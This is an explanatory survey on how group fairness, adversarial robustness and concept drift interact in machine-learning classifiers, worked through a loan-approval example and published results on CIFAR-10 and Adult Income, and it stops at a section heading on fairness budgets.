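# Fairness, Adversarial Robustness and Concept Drift in One Learning System: How They Interact

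## What do fairness, adversarial robustness and concept drift mean, and how is each measured?

A classifier is a program that learns from past cases with known answers to sort new cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, and mail providers use them to catch spam. Classifiers are usually judged by their average accuracy on new cases that resemble the old ones. Researchers in three large fields study what else a classifier needs. Those in algorithmic fairness study whether decisions and errors are spread evenly across groups of people. Those in adversarial robustness study whether a classifier still works when someone deliberately alters its inputs, and those in concept drift study how it can keep working as the conditions that produce its data change. Each field has its own definitions and benchmarks, though a deployed system may need to be fair, robust and able to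 adapt to change all at once.

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict whether individual applicants will repay their loans, based on the income, existing debt, hours worked per week and other details in their applications. The bank must treat men and women alike. Some applicants will adjust their entries to get approved. The model also has to work in next year's economy, although it learned from past years' loans.

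### Fairness between groups

Suppose 1,500 people apply, with the following invented results. The table shows what the rejected applicants would have done, which no real lender knows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Would repay | 600 | 200 |
| Would repay, and approved | 480 | 140 |
| Would default | 400 | 300 |
| Would default, and approved | 80 | 30 |
| All approved | 560 | 170 |

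Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves an applicant, and Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of applicants who would repay that the model approves, which is 480/600 = 80% for men and 140/200 = 70% for women. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of applicants who would default that the model approves, which is 20% for men and 10% for women. The common fairness measures follow from these counts.

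- Demographic parity difference: DPD = P(Ŷ = 1 | man) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = 56% − 34% = 22 points.
- Equal-opportunity difference: EOpp = P(Ŷ = 1 | man, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, Y = 1) = 80% − 70% = 10 points.
- Equalized odds: both the TPR gap and the FPR gap must be zero. Here each is 10 points, so the model fails.
- Accuracy parity: P(Ŷ = Y) must be equal across groups. The model is right on 800 of 1,000 men (80%) and 410 of 500 women (82%), a gap of 2 points in the women's favour.

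Many papers report only the size of a gap, but *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) also reports its sign, which matters because it shows which group the gap favours. For more than two groups, *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) uses the largest accuracy gap between any two of them. A related measure, worst-group accuracy, is the lowest accuracy of any group, here the 80% for men.

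The measures conflict sharply on the same 1,500 decisions. The model approves women much less often than men, but its decisions about women are slightly more accurate. This is because it is stricter with women, and strictness gives high accuracy in a group where most applicants would default.

Researchers have long disagreed about which measure is right. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It permits a bank to approve well-qualified men and unqualified women, so long as the percentages match. It also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. A perfect model would approve 60% of the men and 40% of the women in the table, which gives a DPD of 20 points. Equalized odds and its weaker form, equal opportunity, always allow a perfect model. However, these criteria assume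 that the recorded outcomes are free of bias, as Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*. If women defaulted more often because the bank charged them higher interest, equal opportunity would still be calculated as if those defaults accurately reflected the women's creditworthiness.

Models can also fail equalized odds in different ways. The loan model above is stricter with women on both rates, which the bank could fix by moving a threshold. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which an orange group has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2, while a blue group has 0.4 for both. The decisions for the blue group are no more informative than saying "yes" at random 40% of the time, and fixing this requires better data or a better model.

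The link between the first two measures is exact. Let π stand for the share of a group that would repay. Rivas and Frank derive the identity

DPD = π(men) × EOpp + (1 − π(men)) × (FPR gap) + (π(men) − π(women)) × (TPR(women) − FPR(women)).

For the bank this gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 6 + 4 + 12 = 22 points. More than half of the DPD comes from the last term, the difference in repayment between the groups, and would remain even if the model had identical error rates for men and women. The identity also shows that one measure does not determine the other. Rivas and Frank prove that when the DPD is exactly zero, EOpp can take any value from −1 to 1. In the extreme case, half of each group would repay. The bank approves every man who would repay and no man who would default, but it approves every woman who would default and no woman who would repay. This satisfies demographic parity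 because the bank approves 50% of each group.

All of these are group measures. Individual fairness instead requires that similar people receive similar decisions. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) expresses this as a requirement that the distance between two outputs not exceed a constant times the distance between the two people. This resembles robustness, which also requires that nearby inputs get nearby outputs. But for fairness, what counts as "near" is a judgement about who deserves the same treatment, while for robustness it is a guess about what an attacker can change.

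### The other "fairness"

Much of the robustness literature uses "fairness" differently, to mean equality between output classes, the labels that a model assigns, such as "cat" or "car". *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) calls this "robust fairness" and sets two goals: equalized accuracy, where the error rate is the same for every label, and equalized robustness, where the same holds for the error rate under attack.

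For the bank, the labels are "repays" and "defaults". The model correctly classifies 620 of the 800 people who repay (77.5%) and 590 of the 700 who default (84.3%), so the class-wise disparity is 6.8 percentage points. The calculation doesn't include sex, so the bank could eliminate this disparity while leaving the gaps between men and women unchanged or even widening them.

Fairness between groups of people is easy to confuse with fairness between classes, so a result about cats and cars can be mistaken for one about women and men. Xu and colleagues motivate their work partly with a face-identification system that might protect some ethnic communities less well than others, but they measure fairness between classes of images. Cresswell defines fairness over groups of people, then uses disparities between classes as the main evidence that adversarial training harms it. Rivas and Frank explicitly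 distinguish the two meanings.

### Robustness to an attacker

Anyone claiming adversarial robustness has to specify what the attacker may do. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) do this first in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fixing a set S of permitted changes for each input x. S is usually defined by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a radius ε, which is the largest size allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each entry of x may change by at most ε, independently of the others. Under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the combined length of the change. If ε is 0.3, changing two entries by 0.3 each is allowed under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2, because the combined length is about 0.42.

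Every pixel in an image can change a little, but a loan application includes categories as well as numbers, and some entries are beyond the applicant's control. Rivas and Frank used Adult Income, a standard benchmark for predicting from personal records who earns more than $50,000 a year. They allowed changes to six numeric fields and kept all the categorical ones fixed. They also rescaled each numeric field by its standard deviation, so ε = 0.3 allows a shift of up to 0.3 standard deviations. If incomes in the bank's data had a standard deviation of $20,000, an applicant could misstate income by up to $6,000. The six fields include age and a census sampling weight, which no applicant could plausibly adjust, so Rivas and Frank present their attack as a controlled test on the features and do not claim that it imitates real applicants.

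Given a permitted set, the standard way to look for a harmful change is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each entry whether raising or lowering it makes the model's error worse.
2. Move every entry a small distance α in its harmful direction.
3. If the result lies outside the permitted set, move it back to the nearest permitted point (the "projection").

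Suppose the bank's model approves anyone for whom 2 × income − debt is above zero, with both entries in standardized units. An applicant who would default has income 0.1 and debt 0.6, so the score is −0.4 and the model correctly rejects the application. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.1, the first round raises income to 0.2 and lowers debt to 0.5, for a score of −0.1. The second round raises the score to +0.2, and the model approves the loan. A third round raises the score to +0.5 and reaches the edge of the permitted set, so the projection would undo any further step. Because this model is linear, the harmful direction never changes. In a neural network it changes from point to point, which is why the attack takes many small steps.

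*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. PGD is a search, so its failure to find a harmful change does not prove that none exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly. This gives some confidence in the search, though they allowed that isolated worse points might exist. The attack's strength also depends on its settings. In the training runs of Rivas and Frank, PGD took ten steps of 0.01 from the original input, so it could never move an entry by more than 0.10, although the nominal radius was 0.3. They disclose this, but a reader who compared papers only by stated radius would miss it.

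Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

minimize over θ: E[ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each training example. The outer minimization is ordinary learning on the altered examples that PGD produces. Mądry and colleagues took this min-max form from the older field of robust optimization, and most of the defences in the evidence on fairness and drift derive from it.

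To measure the outcome, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of cases that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change would flip the decision. Robust error is the sum of the two. The bank's model is wrong on 290 of 1,500 applicants, a natural error of 19.3%. If an attack can flip 120 of the 1,210 correct decisions, the boundary error is 8.0% and the robust error is 27.3%. The attack success rate is 120/1,210, or 9.9%, because it is calculated only over the initially correct decisions. Separating natural from boundary error is useful when two interventions are combined, because a fairness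 method might raise robust error either by causing more natural errors or by moving the boundary closer to applicants, and these call for different remedies.

Zhang and colleagues also built a small example in which the most accurate classifier is the least robust. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the true label alternates in stripes of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but every input is close enough to a boundary for an attack to change its predicted label, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because changing the input never changes its answer.

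A bank that approves every applicant has no boundary error. Its DPD and EOpp are zero, and it satisfies equalized odds, as Hardt and colleagues note of any constant prediction. Its decisions also stay the same when the economy changes. But this classifier is useless for deciding whom to lend to. A finding that one property improved another therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

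All of this concerns evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model, as when an applicant overstates their working hours. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training data. For example, fraudsters might take out small loans under a certain kind of false profile and repay them all on time so that the next version of the model will rate that profile as low-risk. Some poisoning attacks aim to degrade the model for everyone, while others target a few chosen cases. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later presents the same pattern at decision time, which requires access to both the training data and the model's inputs.

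Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. PGD needs the model's gradients, so it is a "white-box" attack, which assumes full knowledge of the system. A real applicant learns little more than yes or no and is close to a "black-box" attacker. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests as a way to measure a system against the worst case. Robustness figures are best read as worst-case measurements, not as forecasts of how much fraud a bank will see.

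### Drift

Learning from past cases assumes that future ones come from the same source. Distribution shift is any failure of that assumption. Let X be the application, Y the outcome and A the protected attribute, here sex. Barrainkua and colleagues classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of X, Y and A changes.

| Shift | What changes | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X), while P(Y given X and A) holds | Incomes fall, but people with a given file repay as often as before |
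| Label | P(Y), while P(X given Y and A) holds | Defaults become more common, but defaulters and good payers each look as they did |
| Concept | P(Y given X and A) | Interest rates rise, and an income that used to cover a given debt no longer does |
| Demographic | P(A) | Women go from a third of applicants to half |

Barrainkua and colleagues add that most real shifts combine several of these. A recession would probably bring the first three together. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* also lists dependence shift, a change in the relation between Y and A, which is directly relevant to fairness. An example is women's repayment rate catching up with men's.

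Concept drift is distribution shift over time, and the term has a broad and a strict definition. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels between a start point and an end point. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for "real" drift, a change in how labels depend on inputs. A change in the inputs alone is "virtual" drift, which is visible before the outcomes are known, whereas real drift usually isn't.

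Drifts also differ in how they unfold over time. A sudden drift replaces the old pattern at a single point in time; *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the effect of COVID-19 on consumers as an example. In a gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist until the new one takes over. Some researchers treat incremental drift as a separate type, in which one pattern changes slowly through intermediate forms. In a recurring drift, an old pattern returns; *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud rising each Black Friday.

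Most drift detectors monitor the model's error rate and raise an alarm when it worsens by more than chance would explain. To evaluate detectors, Cerqueira and colleagues inject artificial changes at known points into real data, because nobody knows the true drift points in real streams. An alarm counts as correct if it falls within an acceptable window around the change. The main measures are the share of drifts detected, the share of alarms that are correct, the detection delay, and the rate of false alarms.

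The second job is adaptation, which means updating the model, either by retraining it on recent data or by adjusting it slightly with each new case. An alarm does not always justify an update. Sadeghian and colleagues stress that corrupted data can set off an error-based detector just as drift does. If a software fault made the bank record monthly incomes as yearly ones, errors would jump, and retraining would fit the model to the faulty data. An attacker can also produce such a misleading signal on purpose.

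How well a learner keeps up with drift has to be measured over time, so the usual evaluation is test-then-train, also called prequential evaluation. *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (Lammers, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) describes a procedure in which the current model is tested on each new case and can then be updated with the case's true label, which may arrive after a delay. For labels that arrive late and in batches, *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), a study of fraud detection, describes a version that stores cases in chunks and uses each chunk once its labels are known.

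With loans, a bank may take a year to learn whether somebody repays, so its latest accuracy figure would describe last year's applicants. Sadeghian and colleagues handle this by separating anything that needs labels, which lags by the length of the delay, from anything that needs only inputs, which stays current. The same distinction applies to the fairness measures. The bank can compute DPD today from its decisions and the applicants' sex, but EOpp lags by a year because it requires knowing who repaid. During a drift, the bank can therefore watch DPD live but not EOpp, and Rivas and Frank prove that DPD does not determine even the direction of EOpp.

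### Six questions

The three properties form three pairs, and each pair raises two questions, because a method that improves one property may affect the other without the reverse being true. Cresswell applied this scheme to five desirable properties, including fairness and robustness, and wrote "A ⇀ B" where a method for A harms B. The five did not include coping with drift, and Cresswell deliberately collected only harms. A method for one property can also improve another, so the questions below ask about both harms and benefits.

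| What the bank changes | What it may affect | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Robustness | If the bank narrows the gap between men and women, do false entries work more often or less? |
| Robustness | Fairness | If it trains the model to resist false entries, does the gap between men and women grow or shrink? |
| Fairness | Coping with drift | Does a model trained to be fair cope better or worse with next year's applicants? |
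| Drift adaptation | Fairness | Does regular updating keep the gap small or reopen it? |
| Robustness | Coping with drift | Does resistance to false entries help or hurt when the economy changes? |
| Drift adaptation | Robustness | Does updating on recent loans preserve resistance to false entries or wear it away? |

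## Does adversarial training widen the gaps between classes?

Most research on how robustness affects "fairness" concerns output classes. Much of it builds on a 2020 study in which Xu and colleagues broke down the errors of adversarially trained image classifiers by class. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes of equal size, six of animals and four of vehicles. They trained one network normally and another on PGD examples, in which each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range. The table gives the percentage of images each network misclassified in six of the classes.

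| Class | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

Adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between cats and cars on unaltered images from 9.5 points to 28.7. But error rates roughly tripled for both classes, so the ratio between them hardly changed. Under attack, the ordinary network got every image of every class wrong, so there was no gap between classes. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 17% for cats and 66% for cars. Cats therefore gained much less than cars under attack, and their accuracy fell only on unaltered images.

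Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network, with an attacker limited by the ℓ2 norm, and with randomized smoothing, a defence that adds noise to inputs and comes with a mathematical guarantee. It also appeared on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the error on "8" rose from 6.1% to 19.8% and the error on "1" only from 2.7% to 6.2%. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports gaps in robustness between classes on six datasets. The largest gaps were about 6 points on handwritten digits, 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10 and similar sets, and up to 80 points among twelve classes sampled from ImageNet, a much larger photo set.

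Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made the same discovery in the same year, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. They compared the per-class accuracies of different network designs, and on CIFAR-10 every pair of designs had a cosine similarity above 0.93 (1 would mean the same pattern). Changing the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule made even less difference. This suggests that the data determine which classes are hard. Xu and colleagues wrote that the disparity does not exist in ordinary models, but Benz and colleagues found that it does and that adversarial training enlarges it. The table above supports Benz and colleagues, since cats and dogs already had the most errors before adversarial training.

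### Why hard classes lose most

A class is hard largely because other classes resemble it. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed this by putting the same cat images into two five-class tasks. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when the other four were animals, and the highest when the other four were vehicles.

Ordinary training only needs a boundary that separates cats from dogs. Adversarial training also needs a margin around that boundary, because every altered version of a cat image within the permitted radius must still be classified as a cat. Cats and cars are far enough apart to leave room for this margin, but cats and dogs are much closer together, so some of their images inevitably end up on the wrong side. Training minimizes the average loss, so it places the boundary where the total loss is smallest, even if nearly all of that loss falls on one class.

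Xu and colleagues analysed which class fares worse under adversarial training, using a model with one tightly clustered class and one spread-out class. In an invented example of their model, each data point is a single number and both classes are equally common. The tight class is centred at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class is centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier is a threshold, and an attacker can shift any data point by up to 1. The best threshold is −0.34 without an attacker and 0.24 with one.

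| Error rate | Threshold −0.34 | Threshold 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread-out class, no attack | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Tight class, no attack | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Spread-out class, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Tight class, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Average, under attack | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The attack in effect moves each class toward the other by a distance of 1, which crowds the tight class against the threshold. Raising the threshold corrects the classification of many examples in the tight class and misclassifies only a few more in the thinly spread class. The average error under attack falls by 2.3 points, but the thinly spread class does worse on both measures.

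The model also shows that the gap between classes can widen without a large fall in average accuracy. In the invented case, adversarial training raises the average error without an attack only from 8.5% to 10.1%, while the gap grows from 7 points to 18. This helps answer an objection that Xu and colleagues raised themselves. Adversarial training usually lowers average accuracy, so the wider gap might just be a by-product of a worse classifier. That may still explain part of what happens on CIFAR-10.

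The proof rests on strong assumptions. Both classes follow normal distributions with independent features, the classifier is linear and has the lowest error possible, and the attack is too weak to push one class's centre past the midpoint between the two. In this model, adversarial training makes the easy class more accurate on unaltered inputs, but on CIFAR-10 every class lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues extended the model to cover this by adding many faint features that are useful without an attack but can be overwritten by an attacker. Adversarial training makes the classifier stop using these features, so both classes lose accuracy, and the hard class loses more.

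In this model the hard class is the more spread-out one, whereas the cat experiment suggests that closeness to other classes makes a class hard. Lee and colleagues tested both explanations on CIFAR-10 and found that a class's robust accuracy rose with its average distance from the other classes but showed no visible relation to its variance. They also proved, in a similar two-class model, that moving the classes apart shrinks both the hard class's error and the gap. Their two classes still had to differ in spread, because the distance between two classes is the same for both and cannot by itself make one harder. With three classes of equal spread along a line, distance can make one harder, and the middle class is the hardest because it has neighbours on both sides.

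In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) removed birds, cats, deer and dogs from CIFAR-10 and retrained, and the worst class's error under attack fell from 81.2% to 49.3%. When they instead removed cars, frogs, ships and trucks, cats were no easier to classify and the worst class's error stayed at 80.5%.

### Remedies and their costs

The first remedy was to change how much weight each class gets in training. In fair robust learning, Xu and colleagues start from an adversarially trained network and regularly measure each class's natural and boundary error on held-out images. If a class exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, such as 5 points, its errors get a larger weight in further training. This cut the highest natural error of any class on CIFAR-10 from 33.8% to 22.5% but barely changed the highest boundary error. When they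 raised only the weight on the boundary error for deer, that error fell but the natural error for deer rose.

They therefore added "re-margining", which trains weak classes against attacks with a larger radius. Together the two changes lowered the worst class's error under attack from 82.7% to 69.5%. The average error under attack also fell, from 56.4% to 52.7%, but the average error without an attack rose from 15.5% to 17.0%.

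Lee and colleagues object that this method restrains training on the wrong classes. When a model misclassifies a cat, it usually labels it a dog, so restraining training on cars does little for cats. Their method, DAFA, sets the weights and radii by how similar the classes are, so that a hard class improves mainly at the expense of the classes most similar to it.

Sun and colleagues instead changed the strength of the attack, in what they call balance adversarial training. They noticed that some classes take many more PGD steps to attack successfully than others, and that successful attacks tend to push images into the same few classes. Their procedure stops the attack on each image at the decision boundary and trains on the last version that the network classifies correctly and the first that it misclassifies. A second term in the loss discourages the bias towards those few classes. In their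 tests with PGD, the worst class's error fell from 81.2% to 70.3%, and the average error from 52.9% to 44.5%.

This improvement, which seemed to have no drawback, disappeared in harder tests. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) retested balance adversarial training with AutoAttack, a battery of four attacks that catches weaknesses PGD can miss, and measured 21.9% accuracy on the worst class and 44.9% on average. TRADES, the form of adversarial training on which Sun and colleagues built, penalizes any change in the network's output under attack. It scored higher on both measures in the same tests, with 24.5% and 49.5%.

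Other researchers replaced hand-made rules for the class weights with an optimization. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, add a third layer to the min-max problem:

minimize over θ: maximum over w near uniform: Σ w(c) × (average worst-case loss of class c).

For every batch of images, Zhang and colleagues' method, FAAL, finds the class weights that make the total loss largest, within a fixed distance of equal weights. Without this limit, all the weight would go to a single class. Two passes over the training data raised a large network's worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.4% to 35.7%, while its average accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.8%. Fair robust learning took 80 passes to reach a worst-class accuracy of 33.1%, with an average of 47.0%. When Zhang and colleagues also perturbed the network's parameters during training, worst-class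 accuracy reached 36.9% and the average did not fall. That comparison favors FAAL, because the original network was trained without this perturbation. When they started from a network trained with it, the average fell from 56.2% to 53.9%.

Zhi and colleagues found a formula for the worst weights, so their method, CODAT, needs no separate search. With a different measure of distance from equal weights, the whole problem reduces to minimizing

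average class loss + √(η × variance of the class losses),

where η sets how far the weights may move. With ten classes and η = 0.25, a class whose loss is one standard deviation above the average gets a weight of 0.15 instead of 0.10. The formula makes the trade explicit, since training will accept a higher average loss if the losses become more equal. Under AutoAttack, the worst class on CIFAR-10 rose from 18.8% with plain adversarial training to 32.3%, while the average slipped from 47.0% to 46.6%. Accuracy without an attack fell by about 3 points.

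A fourth approach changes the labels rather than the images or weights. A "soft" label spreads some probability over the wrong classes, for example 80% cat and the rest shared among the others, so it pushes the network less strongly than a label of 100% cat. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on soft labels from a larger robust one. Its method, ABSLD, makes the labels sharper for classes on which the small network does badly and softer for the rest. The paper also tests most of the earlier remedies on the same network, ResNet-18. The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent.

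| Method | What it adjusts by class | Average, no attack | Average, AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | Nothing | 84.03 | 46.44 | 16.80 |
| TRADES | Nothing | 81.45 | 48.17 | 25.90 |
| Fair robust learning | Weights and attack radius | 82.29 | 46.54 | 28.10 |
| Balance adversarial training | Attack strength | 86.72 | 48.18 | 20.70 |
| DAFA | Weights and radius, by similarity | 82.12 | 48.05 | 29.00 |
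| Soft labels (RSLAD) | Nothing | 82.94 | 51.25 | 25.50 |
| ABSLD | Sharpness of soft labels | 83.04 | 50.25 | 31.00 |
| ABSLD with reweighting and re-margining | All of these except similarity | Not given | 49.17 | 35.00 |

Plain adversarial training is a weak baseline, so nearly every remedy compared with it appears to help the worst class without lowering the average. The loss appears when a remedy is compared with the method it builds on. ABSLD builds on RSLAD, which uses soft labels without adjusting them by class. Going from RSLAD to the full combination gains 9.5 points for the worst class and loses 2.1 on average. That trade seems worthwhile if the worst class matters, for example if it is "pedestrian" in a driving system. Still, the worst class remains 14 points below the average, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the trade-off persists.

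The gains are much less certain with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 100 test images each, CODAT raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack from 1% to 2%, a difference of one image.

The trade-off may not be fixed, however. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes a method that regularizes individual hard images and isn't designed to balance classes. It made both the five easier and the five harder classes of CIFAR-10 more robust. The hard classes' low robustness therefore seems to be partly due to how the model is trained, and that part can be corrected without making other classes less robust.

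### Certified measurements

All the robust accuracies above depend on how good the attack was. Without running attacks, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, computed a lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter each prediction. The bound is proportional to the network's confidence in the correct label minus its confidence in the most likely wrong label, and it is zero if the prediction is wrong. They averaged the bound by class for 22 published robust models, 17 trained on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. Cats had the lowest average bound in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four. In two of the ImageNet models, at least one class had an average bound that rounded to 0.000.

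Shah and colleagues also report that the more robust a model is overall, the larger the range between its best and worst class, which they see as new evidence that robustness and fairness conflict. Their figures cast doubt on that conclusion. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest range, 0.11, has an average score of 0.105 and a worst-class score of 0.047. The model with the largest range, 0.43, has an average score of 0.488 and a worst-class score of 0.218, so even its weakest class scores higher than the first model's average. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, is 0.194 for the first model and 0.142 for the second, and across the 17 models it tends to be lower where the average score is higher.

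The scores also depend heavily on how confident a network's outputs are. Those two models have almost the same accuracy under attack, 73.7% and 72.9%, but their average scores differ by a factor of nearly five. The evidence that models are consistently weak on cats is therefore stronger than the evidence that more robust models are more unequal. Since all 22 models were built to be robust, comparing them cannot show how adversarial training affected the gaps.

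### From classes to people

None of these experiments measured a difference between protected groups. A gap between classes can still affect groups differently if the harder label is more common in one group than in another. Suppose that adversarial training makes the bank's model reject an extra 10% of the applicants of each sex who would repay, and changes nothing for those who would default. Accuracy falls by 6 points for men, 60% of whom would repay, and by 4 points for women, 40% of whom would. The accuracy gap grows from 2 points to 4, while the demographic parity difference shrinks from 22 points to 20. The equal-opportunity difference stays at 10 points, because the true-positive rate falls by 10 points for both sexes.

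The last result holds in general. Equal opportunity and equalized odds compare people who have the same label, so an effect that depends only on the label cancels out. Adversarial training would change these measures only if it affected men and women with the same outcome differently. This is plausible given the mechanism behind the class gaps. If creditworthy women's applications resemble those of defaulters more than creditworthy men's do, creditworthy women will lose more approvals when the model must keep a margin around every application. Class weights would not correct this, since they are the same for both sexes. Experiments with protected attributes are needed to find out whether real groups differ in this way.

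## Does adversarial training widen the gaps between protected groups?

Even without adversarial training, groups of people differ in how close they lie to a model's decision boundary. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) named this difference robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. For each group, they computed the share of members whom the model classifies correctly and who lie farther than a distance r from the boundary. If this share falls faster for one group as r grows, smaller changes to the input are enough to flip the model's decisions about that group. Average distances can hide this difference. If half of one group lies at distance 0.1 and half at 0.9, while everyone in another group lies at 0.5, both averages are 0.5, but a change of 0.3 can flip half of the decisions in the first group and none in the second.

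Nobody can compute the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary in a deep network, so Nanda and colleagues estimated an upper bound from the size of a successful attack and a lower bound from randomized smoothing. They tested five standard image networks trained to predict age group on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, race and gender. In all five, predictions were less robust for photographs of Black people than for the rest, and more robust for photographs of Asian people. In one example, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 altered the predicted age group for a photograph of a Black woman but not for one of a white man.

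These were ordinary models, so the differences were there before any adversarial training. Sooksatra and Rivas tested the effect of the training itself in *Adversarial Training Negatively Affects Fairness* (2021). According to Rivas and Frank's summary, adversarial training increased a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds on the Adult Income data. Rivas and Frank later got more mixed results on the same data.

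### Adult Income under attack

Rivas and Frank trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, on 45,222 records to predict who earns more than $50,000. Neither model received sex as an input. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which changed the data split and the starting weights. They then attacked the trained models with PGD at radii of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They measured performance by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners, because a model that predicts a low income for everybody would score well on plain accuracy.

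The table gives averages over the three seeds, without an attack and with an attack of radius 0.3. Gaps are men's rate minus women's, in percentage points. The rows marked "with budget" come from a third kind of training, which adds a limit on the gap between men and women.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, attack | DPD, no attack | DPD, attack | EOpp, no attack | EOpp, attack |
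|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.45 | 64.12 | 18.95 | 23.85 | 12.21 | 13.98 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74.02 | 71.88 | 18.48 | 19.18 | 17.32 | 16.06 |
| Logistic, with budget | 69.14 | 67.30 | 9.13 | 9.17 | −2.97 | −2.74 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.27 | 62.75 | 18.64 | 24.22 | 7.99 | 6.42 |
| Network, adversarial | 77.53 | 74.20 | 18.30 | 18.89 | 8.74 | 9.87 |
| Network, with budget | 74.32 | 71.09 | 10.04 | 9.59 | −8.70 | −9.79 |

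The attack raised the ordinary logistic model's DPD by about 5 points. PGD pushes each input toward the wrong label, so it makes low earners look richer and high earners look poorer. The published rates imply that the share of low earners labelled as high earners rose from 10% to 27% among men and from 2% to 7% among women. More of the low-earning men were already near the threshold. The attack flipped 18.9% of the correct decisions about men and 6.3% of those about women, so men, who receive more positive decisions, were also easier to attack.

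Adversarial training cut the increase in the logistic model's DPD under attack from 4.91 points to 0.70, and the attack success rate from 14.3% to 2.4%. The network improved by similar amounts. Without an attack, however, DPD barely changed. The loss in adversarial training has no term for sex, and much of the gap comes from the data. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the records earn more than $50,000, so even a perfect model would have a DPD of about 20 points.

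Adversarial training widened the gap in true-positive rates between men and women (EOpp). Without an attack, it lowered the logistic model's true-positive rate from 61.6% to 57.6% for men and from 49.4% to 40.2% for women. The drop was more than twice as large for women, as one would expect if high-earning women's records look more like those of low earners than high-earning men's do. The network's EOpp rose by less than a point. There were only three seeds, and EOpp varied by 4 to 5 points between them, but at radius 0.3 adversarial training raised EOpp in all six comparisons of runs with the same seed.

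The training attack could move an entry by at most 0.10, whereas the test attack had a radius of 0.3. The models therefore held up against larger changes than any they had trained on. This robustness depended on generating new attacks throughout training. When Rivas and Frank instead trained the network on a fixed set of altered records, made in advance by attacking an ordinary model, attacks at radius 0.3 succeeded 93.6% of the time.

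### A budget for the gap

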